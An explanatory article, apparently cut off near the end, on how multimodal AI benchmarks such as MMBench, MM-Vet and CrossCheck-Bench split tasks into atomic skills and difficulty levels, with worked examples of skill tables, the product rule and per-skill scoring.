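# Splitting multimodal benchmarks into atomic skills and difficulty levels

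## How a benchmark is split into skills and levels

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images, video or audio as well as text and answers in text. A benchmark for such models is a fixed set of questions with known answers, plus a rule for scoring the replies. For example, a model might have to count the bicycles in a street photograph or add the values of two bars in a chart. *A Survey on Multimodal Benchmarks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 211 benchmarks, with tasks ranging from spotting blur in a photograph to following a long video. Benchmarks usually report one overall figure for accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right.

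The overall score is enough to rank models, but it is much less useful for understanding why a model fails. On the chart question, a model may misread a bar, or read both bars correctly and add them wrongly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, documented models that read both values correctly in one test, added them correctly in another, and still got the full question wrong. Each of these failures counts as one wrong answer in the overall score.

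Two models can also make similar gains on a benchmark while improving at different skills. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) compared several descendants of CLIP, an older model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Two of them, NegCLIP and MACCO, beat the original on the SugarCrepe benchmark by 4.0 and 3.6 points. NegCLIP had become clearly better at recognising single objects, attributes and relations, but it lost 3.0% of that accuracy when the same elements appeared in a full caption, compared with 2.3% for the original CLIP. MACCO had improved less at recognition but lost only 0.4%.

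The common remedy, which *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026) among others recommends, is to break the test into finer abilities and report a score for each.

### One question, several skills

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a handbag on a market stall and asked, yes or no, whether the price on its tag is plausible. The model has to read the tag, recognise the type of bag, and know roughly what such bags cost. If a luxury bag is tagged at one dollar, a model that misreads the price as a thousand dollars will probably answer yes, and so will one that reads the tag correctly but mistakes the bag for a paper carrier. A model with none of these skills will still be right half the time by guessing. *CrossCheck-Bench* (Tian, Si and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models notice contradictions in shop listings, uses a similar example of a one-dollar luxury bag to illustrate one of its skills.

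Benchmark designers call such abilities atomic skills. A skill is atomic only because the designers chose not to split it further. Another team could count finding the tag and reading it as separate skills, and would then list four skills for the handbag question instead of three. A single-skill task needs exactly one atomic skill according to its designers' labels, and a composite task needs two or more.

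### The skill table

After listing the skills, designers mark which ones each task needs in a skill table, a grid with tasks as rows and skills as columns. Papers on AI often call it a capability matrix. Psychometricians, who study tests for people, call it a Q-matrix, a term that *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) credits to work by Tatsuoka in 1983. The example below is invented, as are its results for one model.

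| Task | Reading text | Recognising the product | Judging the price | Chance level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Type out the price on the tag | ✓ | | | 0% | 95% |
| B. Name the product | | ✓ | | 0% | 80% |
| C. Does the name on the tag match the product? (yes/no) | ✓ | ✓ | | 50% | 81% |
| D. Is the price on the tag plausible for the product? (yes/no) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% | 61% |

The chance level is the accuracy that random guessing would reach, which is 50% on yes/no questions, 25% on questions with four options, and close to zero when the model has to write the answer itself. The 61% on task D therefore looks better than it is, because the chance level there is 50%.

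One way to measure the model's reading is the averaged skill score, which is its mean accuracy over all tasks marked in the reading column. That gives (95 + 81 + 61) / 3 = 79%. The same calculation gives 74% for product recognition and 61% for price judgement. But the model reads tags with 95% accuracy when the task requires only reading. Its reading average is 16 points lower because of tasks C and D, where something other than reading may have gone wrong. Chance levels distort the average further. A program that answered at random would score about 33% for reading, 33% for recognition and 50% for price judgement, so price judgement would look like its best skill. The mean can also be taken over questions instead of tasks, but then the largest dataset dominates.

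The score on a single-skill task doesn't mix skills, but it is narrow. Task A, for example, covers only one kind of tag and one instruction. Some skills, such as price judgement, have no single-skill task in this table. To test price judgement alone, a designer would have to give the product and the price in words, so the model would no longer need the picture.

Where no single-skill task exists, designers can use the added-skill comparison, which is the difference in accuracy between two tasks when one is labelled with the same skills as the other plus one or more extra. For example, task D has the same skill labels as task C plus price judgement, and accuracy is 20 points lower on task D. Designers can attribute the whole drop to price judgement only if they know the tasks are otherwise alike, including in their photographs, wording and answer format. A model that scores 81% on task C also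 can't lose much more than about 31 points, however badly it judges prices, because guessing gets about 50% on task D.

### The product rule

Some fall is to be expected whenever a task needs more skills, because there are more ways to go wrong. The product rule puts a number on the expectation. Its logic is older than multimodal models. Embretson and Yang (2006), in *Multicomponent Latent Trait Models for Complex Tasks*, argue that when a task runs in stages, a later stage can only come out right if the earlier ones supplied correct information. Excellent knowledge of handbag prices does not rescue a misread tag. The chances of success at the stages therefore multiply. They contrast this with compensatory models, in which a high level of one ability makes up for a low level of another. Ramírez, Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Complexity of Analogical Reasoning*, add a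 term for guessing, which gives the form that suits benchmarks:

P = g + (1 − g) × p₁ × p₂ × ...

Here P is the predicted accuracy on the composite task, g is its chance level, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the model's success rates on the separate skills. If the model succeeds at every skill, its answer is right. Otherwise it guesses and is right with probability g.

For task C the skills are reading, at 0.95, and recognition, at 0.80:

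P = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.88.

The hypothetical model scored 81%, seven points short. The success rates used in the formula must not be inflated by guessing. Those for tasks A and B are not, because both tasks require written answers. A multiple-choice score must first be corrected with p = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g), where g is the probability of guessing correctly. With four options, g is 0.25, so an accuracy of 85% becomes p = 0.80.

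The rule can also be used in reverse to estimate a skill's success rate from task scores. Accuracy is 31 points above chance on task C and 11 points above chance on task D, so if the rule holds, price judgement succeeds about 11/31 of the time, or 35%. Price judgement now has three different figures: an averaged score of 61%, a fall of 20 points and an implied success rate of 35%.

In Embretson and Yang's version, each stage's probability of success is conditional on success at the preceding stage, so multiplying the probabilities follows the ordinary rules of probability. In benchmarks, the probabilities come from separate tasks, which makes the prediction risky. Multiplying them assumes that success on one skill is independent of success on the others, that every skill is needed, and that each skill is as hard in the composite task as it was alone.

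A model with 80% accuracy on each of two skills gets both right on 64% of questions if its failures on them are independent. It gets both right on 80% if the failures fall on the same questions, and on 60% if they never do. Failures are not independent if, for example, blurred photographs cause errors in both reading and recognition.

*SkillEval* (2026), which infers the skills of language models from their answers, gives clear evidence against the assumption that every skill is needed. On a puzzle about people trading books, models with both relevant skills succeeded 74% of the time and models with only one succeeded 22–33% of the time, which fits a product of the skills, where each one is needed. Another question involved keeping to a word count and writing dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-count skill got it right 97% of the time, compared with 42% for models with only the Urdu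 skill and 12% for models with neither. A skill table would show both questions the same way, as a row with two marks. Recognising the bag may also be unnecessary in the handbag question, because a price of one cent is implausible for any bag.

On equal difficulty, Gandhi and colleagues found that models get worse at telling the right object from a wrong one as the caption names more objects, while extra attributes or relations matter much less. Crowded pictures also make reading harder. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) showed models cards with prices, weights and other facts. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, read every card perfectly when it was shown alone, but got all the facts right only 90.5% of the time when eight cards shared one picture.

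### When the prediction misses

Another assumption in the formula is that a model that succeeds at every skill also gets the whole answer right. Embretson and Yang instead use *a* for the probability of solving the whole task when all its components succeed, and *g* for the probability of solving it when at least one fails. The product rule is the special case in which *a* equals 1 and *g* equals the chance level.

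Wang and colleagues' experiment, from September 2026, allows a check. They put each question to the same model in three forms: read the two relevant values from the image, compute the answer from the correct values in text, and answer directly from the image. On charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 81.1% at reading and 86.8% at computing. The product is 70.4%, and direct accuracy was only 63.5%. On CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, the model Molmo2-O-7B went the other way. It scored 20.9% at reading off the counts and 99.0% at computing, a product of 20.7%, yet it answered 32.4% correctly. (Neither product includes a term for guessing.)

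All three forms used the same questions, so their results can be compared question by question. On the charts, reading and computing both succeeded on 770 of 1,077 questions, or 71.5%, which is almost exactly the rate expected if the two steps were independent. Qwen still failed 158 of those 770 when it answered directly, which makes *a* about 0.79. It also correctly answered roughly 23% of the remaining questions, where at least one step had failed.

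Molmo correctly answered only 42% of the questions on which both steps had succeeded, far worse than Qwen. But it also correctly answered about 30% of the questions on which at least one step had failed, and these made up nearly four fifths of the test. A third of the questions only required comparing two counts, and wrong counts can still give the right order. A model can therefore score above the prediction even if it combines the steps very poorly.

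Both are small open models, and they were instructed not to report intermediate values. When the researchers fed Qwen's own reading of the chart into a separate computing step, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 75.1%, so answering without intermediate values accounts for a good deal of the shortfall.

Accuracy on tasks that combine skills can be much lower than accuracy on the separate skills. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that two Qwen2.5-VL models, after fine-tuning on geometry and on spatial reasoning separately, were nearly perfect at each but solved only 0.6% and 2.2% of the tasks that combined them, down from 49.4% and 46.4% before fine-tuning. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested text-only models with small learned prompts for single operations. On average, pairs of operations succeeded at most 7.6% of the time in one call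 and at least 88.2% of the time over two calls. These settings are artificial, but the results support a theoretical point in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) that, without further assumptions, even perfect accuracy on single skills does not rule out failure on compound tasks.

A result below the prediction can mean that combining skills adds errors of its own, that a skill is harder to use alongside others, or that the task needs a skill missing from the table. A result above the prediction can occur because different skills fail on the same items, because the model can solve the task without one of the skills, or because its guesses beat chance.

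Even when multiplying a model's scores on separate skills closely predicts its score on the combined task, the match is weak evidence for the product rule. Dai and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B choose items from eight cards under three groups of constraints. When only one group applied, the model succeeded in 95.25% of cases with the categorical constraints, 49.50% with the budgets and 29.75% with the compatibility rules. The product of these rates is 14.0%, close to the 13.25% it scored with all constraints together. But as Dai and colleagues point out, dropping constraints makes more selections count as correct, so the three separate scores partly reflect an easier target and the agreement may be an accident.

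### Levels

Many benchmarks also sort their tasks into levels, groups of tasks said to be of similar cognitive depth. CrossCheck-Bench has the standard three: perception, integration and reasoning.

Tasks can be sorted into levels by the number of skills they combine or by the kind of thinking they require. By number of skills, tasks A and B in the invented table belong to perception, task C to integration and task D to reasoning. Li and colleagues, for example, sort by kind of thinking, separating understanding (extracting and integrating information from the input) from reasoning (drawing inferences from it). *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) similarly arranges the history of multimodal testing in four levels, from recognition up to abstract and creative intelligence.

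Ranking questions by the number of skills they need often gives the same result as ranking them by the kind of thinking they need, but not always. The text version of the handbag question, "Is one dollar a plausible price for a luxury handbag?", needs only one skill because there is nothing to read from a picture and nothing to recognise. It therefore belongs at the lowest level by number of skills but at the highest by kind of thinking.

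Neither the list of skills nor the kind of thinking measures a task's difficulty, which is how many models (or people) get it wrong. Smudged handwriting would make task A harder, but it would still be a perception task. Under the product rule, a yes/no version of task B would raise the invented model's score from 80% to 90% with no change in what it can recognise. Dai and colleagues asked four small open models to find the cheapest route between two points, with each link and its cost on a separate card. The correct route always had three links, so adding cards changed neither the skills nor the kind of thinking required. The models found the route in 94.00–99.75% of cases with four cards, but in only 13.25–42.50% with sixteen.

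## MMBench and MM-Vet: one skill per question or several

Two benchmarks from the summer of 2023 set the pattern for most later skill tables. Both split visual question answering into named abilities. In *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), each question tests exactly one ability, while in *MM-Vet* (2023), which appeared a month later, a question can test any combination of six.

### MMBench: a tree with twenty leaves

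MMBench divides perception and reasoning into six broad abilities, and those into twenty narrow ones, such as recognising an image's style, locating an object, reading text and comparing the attributes of two objects. Volunteers wrote questions for one narrow ability at a time, so they had the label before they wrote the question. Version 1.1, from April 2024, has 3,217 multiple-choice questions, with at least 125 for each narrow ability. All MMBench figures here come from that version.

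To keep guessing from inflating the scores, Liu and colleagues put each question to the model several times, rotating the options by one place each time, and counted it as solved only if the model was right every time. A model that always picks A scores zero. One that guesses at random solves about 0.4% of four-option questions, but still solves 25% of two-option questions. The rule lowered the score of GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision, by 10.8 points. The score of OpenFlamingo v2, an early open model, fell from 36.7% to 2.6%.

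MMBench assigns each question to a single lowest-level skill, so the totals for each category are easy to read. Its top-level split between perception and reasoning is no guide to difficulty. All 21 multimodal models in the main results scored higher on attribute reasoning, such as working out what an object is for, than on comparing or relating several objects, which MMBench counts as perception.

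But a question with a single label can still need several skills. One sample question shows a map and asks which country lies north of the one circled in blue. It belongs to the leaf for spatial relationships, yet the model also has to read the countries' names or know them. Recognising celebrities is a perception leaf, but Liu and colleagues list it among the tasks that need outside knowledge. The score on that leaf also depends on whether the model agrees to answer. GPT-4V refused in 1.8% of all attempts, and 74% of the questions it refused were about celebrities. Counting every refused question as correct would raise its overall score from 74.3% to 76.2%. Someone who sees only the score for the perception branch could mistake refusals caused by a company's privacy policy for poor perception.

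### MM-Vet: six labels and sixteen combinations

MM-Vet's six skills are recognition, reading text, knowledge, spatial awareness, arithmetic and language generation, which here means writing a longer answer. Each of its 218 questions is labelled with one to four of these skills, and only 16 combinations occur. For example, explaining a visual joke requires recognition, knowledge and language generation.

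Models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference and grades it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The score for a skill is

S = 100% × (s₁ + s₂ + ... + s_N) / N,

where N is the number of questions carrying that skill's label and s₁ to s_N are the grades on them. This is the averaged skill score, taken over questions, and a question with four labels enters four of these averages.

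The table below gives the results of two open models from August 2023, InstructBLIP-14B and LLaVA-13B. Each joins an image encoder to a language model, which in this version of LLaVA is Meta's LLaMA-2. *MM-Vet* gives the size of each skill combination only as a share of the test, so the question counts in the table are reconstructed. Weighting the combination scores by these counts reproduces the published skill scores.

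| Skills needed | Questions | InstructBLIP-14B | LLaVA-13B (LLaMA-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, knowledge, long answer | 62 | 8.1 | 29.8 |
| Recognition | 37 | 74.3 | 59.5 |
| Recognition, spatial | 12 | 50.0 | 58.3 |
| Recognition, knowledge | 9 | 11.1 | 27.8 |
| Recognition, reading, knowledge, long answer | 8 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Recognition, reading, spatial, long answer | 8 | 15.2 | 56.8 |
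| Recognition, reading, spatial | 7 | 14.3 | 28.6 |
| Recognition, reading | 4 | 70.0 | 50.0 |
| Recognition, knowledge, spatial | 2 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, reading, spatial, arithmetic | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Reading, spatial | 26 | 14.6 | 21.2 |
| Reading, spatial, arithmetic | 14 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Reading | 12 | 19.2 | 36.2 |
| Reading, arithmetic | 11 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Reading, knowledge, spatial | 3 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
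| Reading, spatial, long answer | 2 | 15.0 | 8.0 |

InstructBLIP scores 74.3 to LLaVA's 59.5 on the 37 MM-Vet questions that need only recognition, but its average across all 150 questions that involve recognition is lower, at 30.8 to LLaVA's 39.2. The remaining 113 questions need additional skills, and the largest group is the 62 that also need knowledge and a long answer. LLaVA's lead on those 62 is equivalent to 13 correct answers, which outweighs InstructBLIP's lead of five or six on the recognition-only questions.

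InstructBLIP's trouble seems to lie in knowledge or writing, but a developer who reads the recognition column would conclude that it needs a better image encoder. The model's training may explain its trouble, since it included question-answering datasets such as VQA v2 and GQA, where most answers are a word or two long.

A lead of five or six questions out of 37 could be luck. However, three related models had the highest scores on recognition alone in that round of tests: InstructBLIP-14B, InstructBLIP-8B (69.9) and the older BLIP-2 (65.1). BLIP-2 ranked near the bottom on the averaged score, at 27.5.

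The other columns have the same problem, and in some it is worse. Only recognition and reading have single-skill tasks. All 26 arithmetic questions also need reading. Knowledge and long answers can barely be separated, because 84 questions need knowledge, 80 need a long answer, and 70 need both. Across the 16 systems in the first results, the knowledge and long-answer scores never differed by more than six points.

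### Does a better language model see better?

*MM-Vet* attributes part of LLaVA's recognition score to its language model. LLaVA-13B scored 39.2 on recognition with LLaMA-2 and 30.9 with the older Vicuna. The paper calls the size of this gain surprising and suggests that a stronger language model might help the system understand the question and pick out the relevant parts of the image.

Better long answers from the stronger language model do not explain most of the gain for this pair, despite what the reversal above might suggest. On the 37 questions that require only recognition, the score rose from 41.1 to 59.5, which accounts for a little over half of the total gain.

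The two versions of LLaVA in this comparison also had different training data. A third version, which used Vicuna with the newer data, scored 59.7 on recognition alone, about the same as the LLaMA-2 version. The third version also received sharper images, which may have helped, but the newer data could account for the LLaMA-2 version's whole gain.

Four other pairs of models in the same results are better matched. Within each pair the image encoder and the training data are the same, and only the size of the language model changes. (The sizes below are billions of parameters in the whole system.)

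| Smaller → larger language model | Recognition alone | Recognition, knowledge, long answer | Averaged recognition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Vicuna, 7B → 13B | 46.6 → 41.1 | 17.1 → 25.2 | 28.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA with LLaMA-2, 7B → 13B | 57.0 → 59.5 | 18.8 → 29.8 | 32.9 → 39.2 |
| MiniGPT-4, 8B → 14B | 47.9 → 47.5 | 14.2 → 21.1 | 27.4 → 29.9 |
| InstructBLIP, 8B → 14B | 69.9 → 74.3 | 18.0 → 8.1 | 32.4 → 30.8 |

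The averaged score always moves in the same direction as the middle column, but in three of the four pairs it moves in the opposite direction from the score on recognition alone. None of the changes on recognition alone exceeds about two questions, so there could be a modest real effect too small to detect here, but nothing in these pairs suggests that a larger language model recognises things better. InstructBLIP, in the last row, was the only family in which the larger model did worse overall, an exception the designers noted but did not explain. The loss on questions needing knowledge and a long answer more than accounts for it.

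MMBench gives the idea better support. Liu and colleagues compared LLaVA models with the same image encoder and multimodal training data. When InternLM2-20B replaced Vicuna-13B, scores rose on all six of the broader abilities. They describe the gains as especially large for reasoning, but the gains average 5.7 points over the three reasoning abilities and 5.8 over the three perception abilities. Longer answers can't explain the gains, because the model only has to choose an option. But it also has to understand the question and choose the same answer when the options are reordered. A better language model might help with both, and neither skill has its own leaf in the tree.

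### Combinations with one or two questions

MM-Vet's results for each combination of skills include many round numbers. In the first round of tests, every score for the combination of recognition, knowledge and spatial awareness is 0 or 50, because only two questions test it. According to Hugging Face's *MM-Vet* page, which hosts the labelled questions, one is which of two jets is larger (they are the same size) and the other is whether a person is bigger than a car.

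Five of MM-Vet's sixteen skill combinations have fewer than five questions each, twelve in total. The oddest result comes from MM-ReAct, a system in which a language model calls outside tools for jobs such as reading text. On the three questions that combine reading, knowledge and spatial awareness, it scored 100 with GPT-3.5 and 0 with the much stronger GPT-4. The MM-Vet paper also reports that the GPT-4 version came first in five of the nine rarest combinations, but those nine have only 44 questions in total.

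One skill combination in MM-Vet has only one question, which asks what a girl will write on a blackboard. The answer is 14. Fifteen of the first 16 systems scored 0 on it, and MM-ReAct with GPT-3.5 scored 80. An answer that is a single number should be either right or wrong, but the published scores are averages over five gradings, so GPT-4 may have accepted the answer four times and rejected it once. It may also have given partial credit. Repeated gradings changed most total scores by only a few tenths of a point, but they can greatly change the score for a combination with one question.

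Even the larger combinations are a poor basis for judging the effect of adding a skill. GPT-4V, which the designers tested for a later version of the paper, scored 77.5 on questions that need only reading, 68.6 on those that also need spatial awareness, and 73.9 on those that need arithmetic as well. MM-ReAct with GPT-4 followed the same pattern, scoring 83.0, 69.2 and 78.6. Under the product rule, an extra skill can't raise accuracy, but these combinations use different questions. One of the reading questions asks for all the text on a title page of Shakespeare's plays, including the old spelling. One that also needs spatial awareness and arithmetic asks whether the garage or the living room is bigger on a floor plan, and a random guess between the two has a 50% chance of being right.

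The labels are matters of judgement too. "What is d in the last equation?" is labelled as reading and arithmetic, while "What is y in the last equation?" is also labelled as spatial awareness. Naming a dish or a landmark counts as recognition alone, but giving the face value of a banknote also counts as knowledge. One combination of skills has 11 questions and another has 14, so moving one question into or out of either can shift its score by several points.

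### MM-Vet v2 and the position in 2026

*MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) kept the 218 questions and added 299. It also added a seventh skill, understanding sequences of images and text, because the original test allowed only one image per question. A typical new task shows two pictures and asks for three differences between them. Some models scored much lower on the new skill than overall. Qwen-VL-Max, from Alibaba, scored 55.8 overall but 27.3 on questions with sequences. In August 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 71.8, followed by GPT-4o with 71.0.

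None of the extra questions appears to combine reading with arithmetic, the combination with the fewest questions in the original test. Its scores still come in elevenths, give or take partial credit, and five models tie at 63.6, which is seven right out of eleven. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4V draft the long reference answers, which experts then corrected. Because GPT-4 is the grader, this may favour models that write in a similar way.

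As of 2026, both benchmarks are mainly of historical interest. Stanford AIMS's *MMBench V1.1 recorded answers*, a database of item-by-item results from 251 test subjects, is useful for statistical work but lists MMBench as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. On MM-Vet, GPT-4V scored 67.7 in 2023, and the best score on Wizwand, a site that collects published results, was 85.6 in June 2026. Such comparisons are rough because the models used as graders score answers differently. When the designers checked graders against people, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.04 and Claude 3 Opus by 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1.

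The highest MM-Vet v2 score on Wizwand was still 71.8. After two years of rapid progress, this almost certainly means that developers have stopped reporting the test, not that it has stayed hard. LLM Stats' *MMVet Leaderboard* had only two entries for the original MM-Vet, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL family.

High scores on either test are also hard to interpret now, because the questions may have leaked into models' training data. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj place both among the fixed tests built largely from web material, for which researchers can only check for leaks after the fact. MMBench at least withholds the answers to 60% of its questions, whereas MM-Vet's answers are public.

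### Choosing between a tree and several labels

MMBench's skill tree is better than MM-Vet's labels for comparing models on a specific ability. Each question counts toward only one leaf, every leaf has a reasonable number of questions, and a weakness in one leaf doesn't lower the scores of the others. MM-Vet questions have 2.3 labels on average, so one wrong answer typically lowers two or three skill scores, regardless of which skill caused the error.

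The tree doesn't help with composite tasks, though. If a model fails a question about a table, MMBench records only a failure in the leaf for tables, diagrams and layouts. MM-Vet's labels at least let us look up how the same model does on reading alone. The InstructBLIP reversal is visible only because MM-Vet reports scores for each combination of skills as well as the average for each skill. If it had reported only the averages, labeling a question with several skills would have been worse than labeling it with one.

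MM-Vet's weakness is therefore mostly that it is small. Giving each of its 16 skill combinations 125 questions, the minimum for a leaf in MMBench, would take 2,000 questions, well below MMBench's total. Single-skill tasks for arithmetic and knowledge would add a few hundred more. However, open-ended questions with reference answers take a lot of work to write, and Yu and colleagues report that crowdworkers struggled to write good ones.

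Later designers have tried to combine the two approaches. *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025) arranges skills in a tree under knowledge, perception and reasoning, and links each of 18 datasets to several places in the tree. This takes much less work than labelling questions one by one, and it gives each row of the skill table hundreds or thousands of questions. However, all the questions in a dataset share the same skill labels, even those that need only half of the skills.

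## CrossCheck-Bench: seven skills, fifteen datasets, three levels

CrossCheck-Bench also assigns one set of skill labels to each dataset, and it combines them with the usual three levels of perception, integration and reasoning. Tian and colleagues, most of them at ByteDance, released the paper in November 2025, and the AAAI conference published it in March 2026.

Most earlier tests pair pictures with text that agrees with them, so they don't test whether a model notices a contradiction, such as a shop listing that describes formal wear but shows a sports shoe. CrossCheck-Bench has 14,690 questions in fifteen datasets, nearly 1,000 per dataset on average, so its skill table avoids MM-Vet's problem of rows with only one or two questions. Tian and colleagues contrast their work with SpaCE-10, a benchmark from earlier in 2025 that tests ten spatial skills but not on conflicting evidence.

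### The seven skills

In their appendix, Tian and colleagues define the skills as follows. (OCR, or optical character recognition, is the usual term for reading text from images.)

| Code | Skill | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Spatial anchoring | Identify and locate the main object or region in an image | Finding the main product in a cluttered shop display |
| A2 | Character recognition | Read letters and numbers in an image, even if stylised or partly covered | Reading a brand name on packaging |
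| A3 | Attribute comparison | Compare fine visual details such as logo shape, texture or colour | Deciding whether two logos belong to the same brand |
| A4 | Cross-modal alignment | Judge whether an image and a text refer to the same object or concept | Checking a listing's picture against its text |
| A5 | Value plausibility | Judge whether a number or category is plausible in context | Spotting a price that suggests fraud |
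| A6 | Region-constrained OCR | Read the text in a given part of an image | Reading the brand name in the central area of a product |
| A7 | Rule compliance | Apply explicit rules or policies to detect violations | Flagging a listing that breaks intellectual property policy |

Some of these skills overlap. Reading text in a given region seems to combine spatial anchoring and character recognition, and a model that reads badly should do badly on both A2 and A6.

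### The mapping

The next table gives the full mapping. "Video" marks datasets that show the model several frames, usually from a product-sales livestream. An SPU (standard product unit) is a product model, and an SKU (stock-keeping unit) is one version of that product, such as a particular size and colour.

| Level | Dataset | Question | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 | A7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
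| Perception | LogoDiff | Do two logos belong to the same brand? | | | ✓ | | | | |
| Perception | BrandRecognition | What is the brand? | | ✓ | | | | | |
| Perception | ProductMainPart | Is the main product clearly identifiable? | ✓ | | | | | | |
| Perception | ProductMainPartOCR | What text is on the main product? | | | | | | ✓ | |
| Perception | ProductDiff (video) | Which product matches the one in the video? | | | | ✓ | | | |
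| Perception | StylePrice | Which price is most reasonable? | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Integration | BrandRecognition (video) | What is the brand? | | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Integration | SPU | Which of four products is the same as this one? | ✓ | | ✓ | | | | |
| Integration | SKU | Are two listings for the same product? | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Integration | BrandCategory | Does the brand sell this kind of product? | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | |
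| Reasoning | BrandCircumvention | Does the seller hide the brand? | ✓ | | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning | BrandCircumvention (video) | Does the seller hide the brand? | ✓ | | | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning | BrandIntent | How does a detected brand relate to the product? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning | ProductIntent | Is this item for sale? | ✓ | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Reasoning | BrandIntent (video) | How does a detected brand relate to the product? | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

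Each of the six perception datasets tests one skill, and together they cover every skill except rule compliance. The integration datasets each test two or three skills, and the reasoning datasets each test three to six.

A simple rule reproduces all fifteen levels: datasets with one skill are perception, datasets with rule compliance are reasoning, and the rest are integration. The number of skills alone doesn't quite determine the level. SKU, BrandCategory and BrandCircumvention each have three skills, but only BrandCircumvention needs rule compliance, so it counts as reasoning and the other two count as integration. If models do worse on the reasoning datasets, we therefore can't tell from the labels whether they struggle with deeper thinking in general or with applying rules in particular.

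Only StylePrice and SKU are labelled as requiring value judgement, even though the paper's opening example is a suspicious price, and neither is a reasoning dataset. Tian and colleagues write about what happens "when all capabilities (A1–A7) are required", but none of their datasets requires all seven. They also report that a prompting method helped most on tasks such as those combining value judgement with rules, but no task in the mapping combines the two.

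### From listings to questions

Tian and colleagues started with 22,800 listings from large shopping platforms, in five languages and more than 30 product categories. They turned each listing into a "clue graph", essentially a list of facts. Each fact consists of the thing it describes, its source (image or text), an attribute and a value.

For example, one of their sample questions uses a listing titled "Set of 3 Cetaphil Baby Gentle Wash And Shampoo". (Cetaphil is a skincare brand.) Its clue graph might include these two facts:

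- shampoo, text, brand, Cetaphil
- bottle, image, printed name, Cetaphil

If the second fact had a different brand name, a program could find the contradiction by comparing the two.

Software did most of the extraction. Object detectors found the items in the images, a small language model picked out the products and brands in the text, and templates and GPT-4o supplied the attributes. GPT-4o then flagged disagreements between image and text facts, which the team corrected. This step may have removed some genuine contradictions, because a seller's false claim and an extraction error can look the same in a clue graph. Annotators later added artificial contradictions, for example by swapping prices or brands.

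A manual audit of 15% found the results 98.2% accurate. The finished clue graphs contain 12.7 facts on average. If the 98.2% applies to single facts and errors are independent, about a fifth of the listings have at least one wrong fact (1 − 0.982^12.7 ≈ 0.21).

The team then used a different method to write the questions for each level. For perception, they used more than 45 templates to turn facts from the clue graphs into questions. For integration, GPT-4o drafted the questions and people revised them. For reasoning, experts wrote the questions by hand. This makes the levels harder to compare, because a model might find GPT-4o's questions easier than an expert's for reasons unrelated to the skills being tested. GPT-4o also grades the open-ended answers, and GPT-4.1, a closely related model, is one of the thirteen models tested.

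Experts checked every question. Three reviewers then examined 40% of the questions for ambiguity and shortcuts, and flagged 12% of those for revision. If the other 8,800 or so questions had faults at the same rate, more than 1,000 of them would need revision.

On a separate check of 10% of the questions, annotators agreed 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement. Both figures are high, but Tian and colleagues don't specify whether the annotators were agreeing about the answers, the skills or the levels. Two people who follow the same instructions can also agree that a question requires reading when it does not.

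The team reports over 450 hours of human work. If the true figure is close to 450, that is less than two minutes per question. Each task had two annotators and a verifier, and experts also had to write the reasoning questions, so nobody can have spent long checking each skill label.

### Who chose the levels

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each proposed a level for every task. They agreed in 76% of cases, and experts overrode the models' vote in 18%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the models tested.

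It is not clear whether the "tasks" the models voted on were datasets or single questions. If they were datasets, the experts disagreed with the models on about three of the fifteen. If they were questions, the votes are hard to reconcile with the published results, in which all questions in a dataset have the same level. Any question that the experts moved to another level would also have had to move to another dataset.

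It is also unclear why a vote was necessary. According to the main text, a perception task isolates one skill and an integration task combines two or three, so counting the labels should be enough to separate them. The definition of reasoning is looser. A model must combine several clues, apply common sense or specialist knowledge, and resolve implied contradictions. By that definition, BrandCategory could well be a reasoning dataset, because it requires knowing what a brand sells.

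Tian and colleagues also call the levels "difficulty" labels, and as part of quality control they used models to filter questions and balanced for difficulty. They don't explain how the filter worked. If they used the models' right and wrong answers to decide which questions to keep at each level, some of the drop in accuracy from perception to reasoning would come from that selection.

### One product at three levels

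The paper opens with a case in which a model answers a perception question about a product correctly, then fails the integration and reasoning questions that depend on it. For a similar case based on the Cetaphil listing in the sample questions, suppose a seller replaces the shampoo with a phone charger that has a Cetaphil sticker on it and changes the title to "Cetaphil phone charger".

1. **Perception.** BrandRecognition asks for the brand, or "Unknown" if there is none. The expected answer is presumably still Cetaphil.
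2. **Integration.** BrandCategory supplies the name Cetaphil and the picture, and asks whether the brand sells products in this category. The model has to recognise a phone charger and know that Cetaphil makes skincare. The answer is no.
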